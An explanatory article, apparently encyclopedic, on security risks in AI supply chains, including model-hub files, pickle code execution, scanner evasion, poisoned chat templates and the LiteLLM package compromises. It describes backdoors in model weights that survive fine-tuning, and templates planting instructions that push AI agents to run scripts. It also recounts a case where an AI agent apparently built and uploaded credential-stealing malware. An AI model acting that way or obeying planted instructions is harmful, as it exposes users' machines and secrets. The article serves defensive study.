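# Cybersecurity of AI supply chains, with face recognition and robotics

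## What AI systems are assembled from

An AI supply chain consists of the datasets, models, programs, machines and services that people use to build and run an AI system, and the organisations that provide them. Supply chain security deals with how a fault or intrusion in one of those parts reaches the systems that rely on it, and how to prevent that. Much of the subject comes from ordinary software security. The consequences are more physical in face recognition, where a faulty or compromised part can open a door to the wrong person, and in robotics, where it can make a machine move in unintended ways.

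Few developers make every part of an AI system themselves. A company that wants a program to sort its customers' letters will usually download a language model that someone else trained, adjust it with some of those letters, connect it to freely available code and rent a computer to run the result. A component is any part that a developer can obtain separately. A dependency is a component that the system needs to work, and a supplier is anyone who makes, hosts, updates or operates a component for someone else.

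### Why developers reuse other people's work

Developers reuse published models mainly because training one from scratch takes so much data and computing power that only a small number of organisations typically do it, as Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) observe in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until its outputs fit the training examples. The weights then determine what the model does. Everyone else starts from finished weights, which a single function call can fetch and load. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compare this to the way programmers have long used code libraries. A developer can then fine-tune the model by training it further on their own, smaller dataset. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*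 (2026) calls the original the parent model and the result its child. Because the child starts from the parent's weights, it can inherit the parent's faults as well as its abilities.

Developers publish and download most of these models on model hubs, chiefly a website called Hugging Face. It hosted over 2.5 million public models in February 2026, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a guest article by Melina Beykou for the British defence think tank RUSI. By August it hosted 2.96 million, according to Hugging Face's mid-year analysis, as reported in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Just 1.5% of the model repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. One small, years-old model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers that search software can compare, drew about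 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Automated systems inflate such counts, as Hugging Face concedes in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), so they don't show how many people use a model. Still, a fault in a model that popular would affect many systems.

It is hard to say how widely a model has been reused, because nobody keeps a reliable record of which models derive from which. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's own figure in August was over 300,000. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reviews earlier research that found dependencies between models to be often implicit and poorly tracked. Projects also seldom change the models they use. Banyongrakkul and colleagues studied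 2,814 release-to-release updates in 323 open-source projects and found that only 406 changed which models the project used, mostly by adding models. That is about a third of the rate for code libraries.

Code reuse is older and more extensive. A package is a bundle of reusable software that a programmer installs from a public registry, such as PyPI for the Python language. Installing a package automatically installs the other packages it needs, called indirect dependencies, which often nobody on the project has ever looked at. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects that together cover an AI system from data collection to daily operation. The projects declared 4,664 packages, and including indirect dependencies brought the total to 11,508. The projects themselves contained 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages contained another 309 million, nearly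 four times as much. The real totals are probably higher, because the researchers did not trace indirect dependencies for components written in C and C++.

### The six kinds of component

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published guidance on AI supply chains on 16 October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined the revision. The agencies recommend safeguards and list six kinds of component, which provide a useful outline of the field.

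Training data are the examples a model learns from, such as a folder of photographs labelled with the names of the people in them. The model is the product of training, such as a speech recogniser downloaded from a hub. Software means the programs around the model, such as the package that opens its file. Infrastructure is the computing environment in which all this runs, such as a rented group of servers with its storage. Hardware means the physical devices, typically graphics processors in AI. It comes with a driver and with firmware (the built-in software that operates a device), and the agencies point out that both give attackers additional targets. A third-party service is work that another organisation does on its own machines, such as running a language model that answers customers' questions over the internet.

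These categories overlap somewhat. A service of the last kind contains all the other kinds of component, and the customer sees none of them. Beykou similarly complains that buyers of AI products in general can see little or nothing of the underlying data and weights, or of the services that keep the product updated.

### Flawed parts, hostile parts and suppliers

A supply chain weakness is a fault, a planted function or a misused access right that enters a system through one of its components or suppliers. This definition covers four different situations.

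The most ordinary kind of weakness is a programming mistake that someone later finds a way to exploit. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, several major AI frameworks have had critical flaws of this sort. Some allowed remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. Installing a corrected version usually solves the problem.

Other components are designed to cause harm from the start. For example, an attacker uploads a model file containing hidden commands, or registers a package under a name one letter away from a popular one so that people who mistype the popular name install it.

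An attacker can also compromise a good component by breaking into its supplier. The attacker takes over the account or system the supplier uses to publish, then sends out a bad release under the supplier's name. Cesarano and Monperrus note that such a release can carry a valid digital signature, the cryptographic mark that shows who approved a file, because the supplier's real system produced it. Beykou compares this to someone swapping the stock in a trusted warehouse of standard bolts.

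Finally, a supplier may misuse its position. A company that stores camera footage for its clients could look through it, and a device maker could use its update channel to switch a product off. Neither would need to break in, because each already has the access it needs. The Australian guidance lists ownership among the things a buyer should assess, because control over a supplier can affect how a system performs and may change over time. A supplier that deserved trust when the buyer signed the contract may later have a new owner.

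These distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem can worsen another or leave it unsolved. Installing updates promptly is the right response to an accidental flaw, but it can also install a hijacked release. Checking that a file came from the named supplier exposes an impostor but doesn't protect against a supplier acting in bad faith. The situations can also be hard to tell apart, since a deliberate flaw may look exactly like a mistake.

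All four differ from an attack on the finished system. The US standards institute NIST (2025) separates attacks on a model's training, or on the model itself before delivery, from attacks on a system already in use. Its examples of the latter include printed eyeglass frames that made face recognition systems miss the wearer or mistake them for someone else. A 2022 fraud case also involved a system in use. US prosecutors said a man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me, an identity-checking service.

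One way to tell a disguise from a backdoor is to ask whether the attack would work against a model that its makers had trained and delivered honestly. Wigs and printed glasses frames would, but a backdoor works only if somebody has tampered with the data or the weights beforehand. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger could be a pair of glasses, in which case the two attacks would look identical at the door. Attackers often develop a disguise on a substitute model before trying it on the real target, and model reuse helps them because they can test on an exact copy if the target runs a public model.

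### How trouble spreads

Once a bad component is in place, it can do damage by running code, by behaving as its data or weights determine, or by giving away access.

Code is an intruder's fastest way in. A package runs with the permissions of whoever installed it, and some packages start running during installation. Model files in unsafe formats can also run commands when a program loads them, during the step that turns the file back into live program objects, called deserialization. The intruder then usually does something that has little to do with AI, such as copying files or using the machine's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

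An attacker can change a model's behaviour by altering its training data (data poisoning) or its weights. The model still carries out its calculations as designed but gives the answers the attacker wants, and a scanner that searches its files for malicious commands will find none. The alteration can also pass to models derived from the altered one. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training. Developers also merge models by averaging the weights of several, and distil them by training a small model to imitate a large one, so a model may inherit alterations from more than one source.

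Attackers can spread from one system to another using stolen credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a person or a program into an account. The software around a model often contains many of them. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes configuration files, accidentally left readable on the web, that disclose which model providers an organisation uses and the keys to its accounts there. The systems that automatically build and publish software are even more valuable targets because, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, they can hold keys to package registries, model registries and running servers all at once. A thief with such a key could log in to the account. The thief could also publish a new release that puts their own code on other people's machines, as happened with the LiteLLM package early in 2026.

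### A door and a robot

Two hypothetical but ordinary products show how many suppliers an AI system can involve. In the first, an office door opens when a camera system recognises an employee. The system converts each face into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compares it with the embeddings of people allowed to enter. Real products divide this work in various ways.

| Part of the door system | Kind of component | Likely supplier | What the office can inspect |
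|---|---|---|---|
| Camera terminal and its firmware | Hardware | Device maker | The device and its network traffic; rarely the firmware |
| Models that find the face and check that it belongs to a live person | Model | Device maker or a specialist firm | Test results |
| Model that computes the embedding | Model | Another specialist firm, or a publisher on a hub | Test results; the weights, if public |
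| Photographs behind those models | Training data | Research groups, data vendors | Usually a short description at most |
| Matching program and its packages | Software | System vendor and many open-source authors | A list of packages, if the vendor provides one |
| Server with the employees' embeddings | Infrastructure | The office itself or a cloud company | Everything on its own server; settings and logs on a rented one |
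| Remote maintenance | Third-party service | Installer or contractor | The contract and the record of logins |

The other product is a warehouse robot whose arm picks goods from shelves on spoken or written instructions. Its control model, a vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements.

| Part of the robot system | Kind of component | Likely supplier | What the warehouse can inspect |
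|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, wheels and sensors, with firmware | Hardware | Robot maker and its own suppliers | The mechanics; rarely the firmware |
| On-board computer and graphics processor | Hardware | Chip and computer makers | Model numbers and driver versions |
| Middleware, which carries messages between the robot's programs | Software | Open-source project, often with changes by the robot maker | The public source code; the maker's changes only on request |
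| Control model | Model | Research laboratory or company, through a hub | The weights, if public; behaviour only by testing |
| Recorded demonstrations for fine-tuning | Training data | Warehouse staff and strangers on a hub | Its own recordings in full; public ones in principle |
| Wireless network and local server | Infrastructure | The warehouse | Nearly everything |
| Service that assigns jobs and sends updates | Third-party service | Robot maker or a cloud company | A control panel and the contract |

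The strangers in the second table are a real source of robotics data. Hugging Face reports that the number of robotics datasets on its site rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, which made robotics the largest category of data there.

Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish between parts whose behaviour follows from their written contents and parts whose behaviour comes from training. An engineer can read source code or a configuration file and, with patience, work out what it will do. The engineer can also read the weights of a public model, but cannot tell from them how the model will behave when a particular face or box comes into view. The owner has to test for that, and a test covers only the situations somebody thought to include. Customers of a hosted model cannot see even the weights. The provider can put a different model behind the same name, and the customer has no copy of the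 old one to go back to.

Developers report much the same problems. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a trained classifier to identify 312,868 security discussions on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. The total is approximate because they checked the classifier on only 100 posts. They also analysed a sample of 753 discussions by hand. Dependency conflicts and unsafe deserialization were among the most frequent problems. They found that fixes for problems in models and data were scarce and often indirect.

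## Model files and messages that can run code

A downloaded model is usually a folder of several files. The weights take up nearly all the space. The folder also contains a configuration file that describes the model's design, often a template for laying out a conversation, and sometimes programs that the publisher wrote. Some formats for storing weights let a file run commands on the computer that opens it, even though the weights themselves are only numbers. Some of the smaller files can do the same.

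### How a pickle file runs commands

Python, the main programming language in AI, comes with a tool called pickle for saving objects to a file and loading them later. An object can be anything a program works with, from a list of names to a trained model. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, uses pickle for its ordinary save files.

A pickle file contains a series of short instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loading program carries them out in order. Some instructions supply a value, such as a number or a piece of text. Others name a function (ready-made code), which the loader looks up on the computer. Another kind makes the loader call that function with the values supplied so far and keep the result as part of the object. A legitimate model file uses such calls to create empty tables and fill them with weights.

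An attacker can write a pickle file that runs an operating system command when someone loads it. According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, a pickle stores only a function's name and location, never its code. Python already includes functions that run operating system commands, so the file only has to name one and supply the command as text. The loader runs the command while it is still rebuilding the object, so inspecting the finished object is too late to stop it. The remaining instructions can still rebuild a working model, and the user may never notice the attack.

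Python's documentation warns that pickle "is not secure" and that programmers should load only data they trust. It contrasts pickle with JSON, a plain text format for lists and labelled values. Reading untrusted JSON doesn't in itself let anyone run code, because JSON has no way to call a function. JSON also can't represent most of the objects programmers want to save, which helps explain why pickle remains popular.

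A program can make pickle safer by accepting only functions on an approved list. PyTorch's weights_only setting works this way and has been on by default since version 2.6. In April 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let a specially made file run commands even with the setting on, according to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*.

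Pickle is now a minority format among popular new models, but it is not rare. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a new scanner for pickle files, surveyed 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories (folders where publishers keep their files) created between July 2025 and June 2026. It found pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3%.

### Code that travels beside the weights

Many developers load models with Transformers, a library that Hugging Face maintains. It reads the configuration file, builds a model of the design specified there and fills in the weights. The library usually already has code for that design.

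Researchers often want to publish a new model design before the library supports it. They can put their own Python files in the folder and add an auto_map entry to the configuration that specifies which file to use for each part of the model. The library runs these files only if the user has set trust_remote_code to True.

That setting lets the publisher's code do much more than build a model. The code runs with all the permissions of the user's account, so it can read saved passwords or send files to another computer. The publisher can also change the code later. Hugging Face therefore advises users to read the code first and to request one specific version of the repository, but *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* points out that nothing enforces this advice.

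The trust_remote_code setting is off by default, and many organisations forbid their staff to turn it on. In 2026, Pluto Security found that leaving it off had not always stopped downloaded code from running. The Transformers library copied every entry in a downloaded configuration file into its own settings, including settings meant only for internal use. One internal setting selected the code for a particular calculation, and its value could be the address of another repository on Hugging Face. The library would then download that repository and run its code without checking trust_remote_code.

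The flaw had been in every version since 29 August 2025. Pluto Security reported it on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released a fixed version on 4 March. The release notes mentioned a security fix only in passing. The public advisory came out 81 days after the fix, when about 23% of weekly installations were still of vulnerable versions.

Pluto Security counts some 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions while the flaw was open, but far fewer people were probably at risk. Automated downloads inflate this count too, and the flaw worked only on machines with an optional package called kernels, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security counters that machines with kernels tend to be the ones with graphics processors and valuable credentials, which seems fair. It demonstrated the attack on a test machine. People did download the other malicious repository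 it describes, but that one used a cruder method.

A second bug soon followed in how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model for matching points between images. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a malicious repository could again run its code despite the trust_remote_code setting. Both cases support Pluto Security's advice to treat loading any model as running a program, whatever the settings, and to load it in an isolated process without access to important passwords.

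### What safetensors prevents

The safetensors file format has no equivalent of pickle's function calls, so it provides no way to request a command. Each file starts with a short index listing the name, dimensions and position of each table of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights. The loader reads the index and copies the weights into memory. An attacker could still look for a bug in the loader.

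Safetensors protects only the files stored in that format, and a repository may contain others. For example, the main weights in *ART_GuideModel*, published by the Hugging Face user glli, are in safetensors, and the site labels the repository accordingly, but the same folder also contains a pickle file. Nothing suggests that the pickle is harmful, but a user who saw the label could wrongly assume there was none. A configuration file can also point to the publisher's own code, however the weights are stored. Safetensors also preserves weights that have been tampered with, so it does not protect against a backdoor in them.

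A chat model also comes with a conversation template, which arranges the user's messages before the model sees them. Whoever controls the template can slip in extra instructions. Attackers did this in November 2026 with models in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on home computers. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a researcher named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones.

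In the case he studied most closely, the attackers had attached a Windows program to the end of the model file, after the weights. Programs that run GGUF models never read that far, so the model worked as usual. The attackers then changed the template so that the model would begin each answer with a command. If the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords and record keystrokes. Chatting with the model without running the command did not infect the computer. Three other repositories carried hidden instructions intended to make AI agents (programs that can act on the computer themselves) download and run a script without the user's help.

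The five repositories had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The Hong Kong reporter 黃 writes in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保* that the attackers first offered clean files to attract users and altered the template only on 26 November. Many of those downloads may therefore have been harmless. 黃 also relays a warning from the firm Spectrum Security that safetensors would have kept out the attached program but not the poisoned template.

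### What scanners catch and miss

Model hubs and security companies check uploaded files with scanners. A pickle scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them and compares the functions they name with functions known to be dangerous or harmless. Hugging Face shows some of the result to visitors. Its notice on glli's file mentions three imported names, one of which is an ordinary Python container for labelled values. The security company Protect AI, whose results Hugging Face also displays, had completed 4 million scans across 1.4 million repositories by April 2025.

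A scanner's list of dangerous functions is never complete, because Python has a huge number of functions and every installed package adds more. A scanner that instead flags everything unfamiliar will also flag harmless models. Even a low rate of false alarms creates a lot of work. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the 9,544 pickle-based models that *DITTO* counted, someone would have to investigate about 95 harmless models.

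A scanner also must interpret a file exactly as the loader would. If it misreads or fails to scan a file that PyTorch can open, any hidden commands get through. In 2025 the software security company JFrog reported three previously unknown flaws in PickleScan, a common scanner. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* also cites work by Liu and colleagues, who built malicious pickles that evaded current tools, including PickleScan.

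*DITTO* describes a more recent trick. Python lets a program register a short number to stand for a function's name, and a pickle can then refer to the function by that number. An attacker can tamper with the register so that a harmless-looking number refers to a dangerous function. Existing scanners didn't track such changes, so the paper presents a new one that follows how each instruction alters the loader's state. Its developers tested it on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones, and report far fewer false alarms with no loss of detection. However, the malicious models used only attacks the developers already knew about, including their own, so the test didn't measure how well the scanner detects new kinds of attack.

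Some malicious models contain no pickle to scan, and others combine pickles with other ways to run code. On 24 November 2026 JFrog described a short campaign on Hugging Face, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. A new account had published a credential-stealing program disguised as a small version of Meta's Llama model. The configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files, two pickle files contained the same program, and the conversation template was written to break out of the software that processes it.

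Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had produced it. It collected that machine's secrets and posted them to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. They included an access key, a database password and a task list. JFrog concluded from these, with high confidence, that an AI agent called ARTEX had built and uploaded the model. Nobody has identified the person directing ARTEX.

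Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model. It contained only a configuration and code, with no weights for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

Up-to-date software would have stopped most of the first attack. According to ThreatRoundup, PyTorch 2.6 or later blocks those pickle files by default, and Transformers processes templates in a restricted environment that defeats the template trick, although some other servers don't. The attacker's Python files would remain, but they run only if the user has turned on trust_remote_code. The second model depended on that setting. The absence of a warning mattered because it might well have led a user to trust the code.

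### How far flagged models have spread

A warning on Hugging Face helps only if it reaches the people who use the model. To study this, Nguyen, Le and Babar started with 16,977 models that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026 (*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, October 2026). Some could run commands while loading. Others had suspicious changes to their design or contained operations that might do harm once the model was running. They searched public code on GitHub for each model's exact name, then looked for fine-tuned descendants and for applications hosted on Hugging Face.

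| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent of reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Packages built from such code | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 | 419 descendants |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 | 1,239 applications |

About 22% of the flagged models appeared in somebody's code. Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run and often go straight into a working service.

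The paper traces the use of one model, lxyuan/distilbert-student, a classifier that judges whether text is positive or negative. It had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared 594 times in 449 GitHub repositories, including some well-established projects, and 82 hosted applications used it. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, of which only four had moved to safetensors, while the rest kept the older PyTorch format. Scanners had not examined most of the 24, but several carried warnings about their pickle imports.

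A flag means only that a scanner detected something risky, which may or may not be an attack. At one point the paper describes flagged models as confirmed malicious, but its ethics discussion treats flags as signs of risk, not proof of intent. The second reading is safer. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny test file that Hugging Face made for automated software checks.

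The 20 descendants that kept the old format aren't evidence that an infection spread either. A malicious command in the original model would run on the computer of anyone who loaded it to fine-tune it. But when that person saved the result, PyTorch would normally write a new pickle containing the new weights, usually without the command. The descendants still use an unsafe format, so their users have to trust whoever saved the file.

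A mention in code also doesn't prove that anyone loaded the dangerous file. The name might be in an unused script, or the repository might also offer a safetensors copy. To narrow this down, the authors analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects, excluding test code, and traced how each flagged name moved through the program. The name sometimes went directly into a loading command and sometimes passed through variables or the developer's own functions first. Many programs checked a condition before loading, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. None of the recurring patterns included a check of who had made the file or whether it had changed.

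The researchers then examined 554 places where code loaded one of 289 flagged models, and judged that the reported weakness could affect 553 of them. In 272 of these, the developer had used a loading command that offers no relevant safety setting. In another 261, the developer had switched the setting off or left it out. Separately, developers had turned on trust_remote_code in 48 places.

The figure of 553 out of 554 deserves some suspicion. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper noted that its rules for identifying vulnerable use resemble the rules first used to flag the models, and that it gives no evidence that an attacker could exploit these uses. A program that leaves out the weights_only setting is also still protected if it runs on a recent version of PyTorch, though not on an old one, and it may be impossible to tell from the source code alone which version is installed.

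The search also missed programs that assemble a model's name while running, as well as everything in private code and on other hubs. The study therefore doesn't measure how many systems are in danger, but it does show that warnings stay on a model's page when its name is copied elsewhere. For ordinary packages, developers have tools that check a project's dependencies against lists of known flaws and alert them to matches. The authors found no mature equivalent for models.

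One proposal is to build warnings into the Hugging Face functions that download models. Many toolkits use the same few functions, so the warnings would reach the users of all those toolkits.

### One mistake in several companies' servers

When programs exchange pickles over a network, an attacker doesn't have to wait for anyone to download a file. This can happen in inference servers, which keep a model loaded and answer requests to it. A large model may need several processes or machines, which have to pass data to one another. Some servers do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library whose Python version has a function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it.

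In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack used this function on a connection that accepted data from anyone who could reach it. An attacker could have sent a malicious pickle and taken control of the server. Meta replaced pickle with JSON in October 2024. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two conflicting severity scores for the flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10.

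Oligo Security then found nearly the same code in other companies' servers and published the cases together in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. The table shows their status at that time, as reported in *ShadowMQ*.

| Product | Developer | Repair | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with JSON | Fixed, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default | Fixed, May 2025 |
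| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Added a check that messages come from a holder of a secret key | Fixed, May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a data-only format | Fixed, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Partial changes | Incompletely fixed |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft, for research | None | Vulnerable |

These repairs offer different levels of protection. Switching to JSON or msgpack stops messages from calling functions. Nvidia's check blocks senders who don't have the key, but an intruder who obtained it could still send a harmful pickle. Changing vLLM's default engine helps those who use the new one.

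Oligo Security attributes the flaw to copied code, and for some of the products it has good evidence. The vulnerable file in SGLang opens with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Max Server's developers borrowed from both projects. Oligo doesn't trace the copying in such detail for Nvidia's product, whose programmers may have copied the code or independently chosen the same convenient function. The robotics library LeRobot has had a similar flaw in how it receives messages.

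The report gives less evidence of how many servers an attacker could have reached. Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. But much other software uses ZeroMQ, and the company doesn't say how many of the connections led to a vulnerable product. It also lists large organisations that have adopted SGLang, without showing that any of them had an exposed server. Oligo sells software for detecting such attacks, so it has some interest in making the problem look large, but several of the developers confirmed the flaw itself by fixing it.

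Copied code is harder to repair than a shared dependency. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in Transformers, a widely used library, once, and every project that installs it could get the fix by updating. Many were slow to update, but they did not have to write any code. When programmers copy a file into their own project, fixes to the original do not reach the copy. Meta's fix did not protect vLLM, and vLLM's fix did not protect SGLang, so each team had to learn of the problem, find its own copy and write its own fix.

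The usual alerts don't help much with this, because they match the names and versions of installed packages against published flaws. An alert about vLLM won't reach someone who runs only SGLang, even if both contain the same faulty code. In November 2025, a company could have had the latest version of every package on its SGLang server and still lacked a complete fix.

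## Trust in publishers, package registries and model hubs

People who install a package or load a model have rarely read what is in it. They trust it because of who appears to have published it. They often have no practical alternative, since nobody could inspect thousands of packages before starting work. This trust is safe only if the name belongs to the publisher the user has in mind, the publisher controls its own accounts, and the hosting site delivers what the publisher uploaded. In 2026 an impostor used OpenAI's name, and attackers twice published malware under the name of LiteLLM, a popular package. AI agents also broke into Hugging Face, although the company found no evidence that they had altered any public model.

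### The false Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a model for finding and blacking out personal information in text. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a repository name, so the genuine model is at openai/privacy-filter. Soon afterwards somebody created Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which had the same repository name and an account name containing "OSS", a common abbreviation for open-source software. The impostor also copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation.

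The AI security company HiddenLayer discovered the fraud on 7 May and explained it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Unlike the original, the copied page instructed visitors to download the repository and run a program inside it. The program printed fake training output, as an ordinary loader might. It then called a function whose name suggested a check for damaged files, but which fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it without showing it to the user.

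Because the command was stored elsewhere, the attackers could change it without touching the repository. On Windows, the command led, after several more steps, to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Mac and Linux, the attack failed without any message. Safe file formats and careful loading settings did not protect the victims, because they had started the program themselves.

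Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. By then it had topped the site's list of trending repositories, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. It also found that another account had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical loader on 24 April. Several had names borrowed from well-known model families such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

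### Why popularity counts are weak evidence

The likes are the clearest sign of inflation. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 504 had names made up of a first name, a surname and digits, 153 had names made up of an adjective, a noun and digits, and only ten fitted neither pattern.

The downloads are harder to interpret. The 244,000 downloads averaged nearly four per second over 18 hours, but a script can download the same file repeatedly. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many people ran the program, and the true number could be a tiny fraction of the download count.

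Even so, a false download count can attract real users. The trending list shows repositories to people who weren't looking for them, and their downloads then add to the count. To each new visitor, thousands of downloads look like independent approval, although earlier visitors may also have relied only on the count.

A genuine download count also has limits, because it includes downloads of past versions. The attackers who altered conversation templates in November 2026 reportedly offered clean files first, so anyone who visited after the switch would have seen downloads from when the files were clean. A link from the publisher's own website is much better evidence, since an impostor can't easily create one.

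Such a link offers no protection if an intruder has taken over the publisher's real account. Password-stealing programs like the one in the fake Privacy Filter make such takeovers easier. According to KELA data cited by Infosecurity Magazine, these programs had stolen at least 347 million credentials from around 3.9 million machines.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM, a Python package from the company BerriAI, lets a program use many language models through one interface. It often holds the keys to a company's accounts with several AI providers, which makes it an attractive target. It gets about 15 to 20 million installs a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

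The attackers reached it through Trivy, a program that scans software for known flaws. Its maker, Aqua Security, had disclosed an earlier intrusion on 1 March 2026 and replaced its credentials. But the replacement took several days, and Aqua did not cancel all the old credentials at the same time. According to the company, the intruder could have used a credential that still worked to read the new ones (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, 2026).

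On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP published a poisoned version of Trivy and tampered with the component that many projects on GitHub use to run Trivy automatically. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group changed 75 of that component's 76 version labels. Anyone with enough access can point a version label at different code, so a project that requested an old version by its label could receive the malicious code.

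LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of the automated system that tested and published its releases. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how this exposed the package. The company had not specified which version of Trivy to use, and it ran every step of testing and publishing in one shared environment. That environment contained permanent credentials for publishing to PyPI and two container image registries. Trivy didn't need these credentials, but any program running there could read them.

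On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 soon after. They appear to have bypassed LiteLLM's release system by using the stolen credentials directly. The project's public source code remained clean. Both versions searched the machine for passwords and keys and sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 also added a startup file that ran the malicious code whenever Python started.

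Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, reported the malware after it badly disrupted his own computer. When other users tried to discuss the problem on LiteLLM's GitHub page, the owner's account closed the discussion as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded it with messages, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the author's accounts as well, so users could not rely on those accounts to confirm the attack.

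Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and news reports repeated that figure. PyPI counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from the upload until it quarantined the package, which stopped further installations. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine, and its records show that the first complaint arrived only after 79 minutes. Google investigated the effect on one of its own products and found a window of more than six hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. LiteLLM advised anyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check which version they had.

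### Who the March attack affected

Users and automated systems downloaded the two malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. PyPI compared this with the package's usual traffic and estimated that 40 to 50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest. Automated systems that reinstall everything for each test probably made many of these installations, so there must be far fewer victims than downloads.

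Months later, security companies that examined the stolen data estimated the number of victims. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business. CloudSEK put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. These two figures are similar, but eSecurity Planet notes that estimates of the breach's scale vary considerably between research groups. A company's domain in the archive also doesn't prove that the thieves entered its systems. A cloud provider's domain, for instance, might appear only because a customer's key to its service was stolen.

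Mercor, which recruits specialists to write and grade training material for AI laboratories including OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a security incident connected with the LiteLLM compromise. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have obtained the company's data. Mercor's confirmation does not verify what data Lapsus$ had, or explain how Lapsus$, a different group from TeamPCP, would have obtained it.

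The laboratories had reason to worry in either case, because a contractor's files can show what a laboratory is training its models to do and how it grades their answers, which competitors would like to know. A laboratory could be exposed without having installed LiteLLM itself. To foresee this, it would have had to know that its data supplier used LiteLLM, that LiteLLM's makers used Trivy, and that Trivy's makers had not finished replacing their credentials.

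### The second LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM's release system published malware on 21 October 2026, even though LiteLLM had rebuilt the system after March. LiteLLM had separated testing from publishing and begun to sign its container images. It had also replaced its permanent PyPI credential with short-lived ones, which a thief has to use almost immediately. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish a release, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

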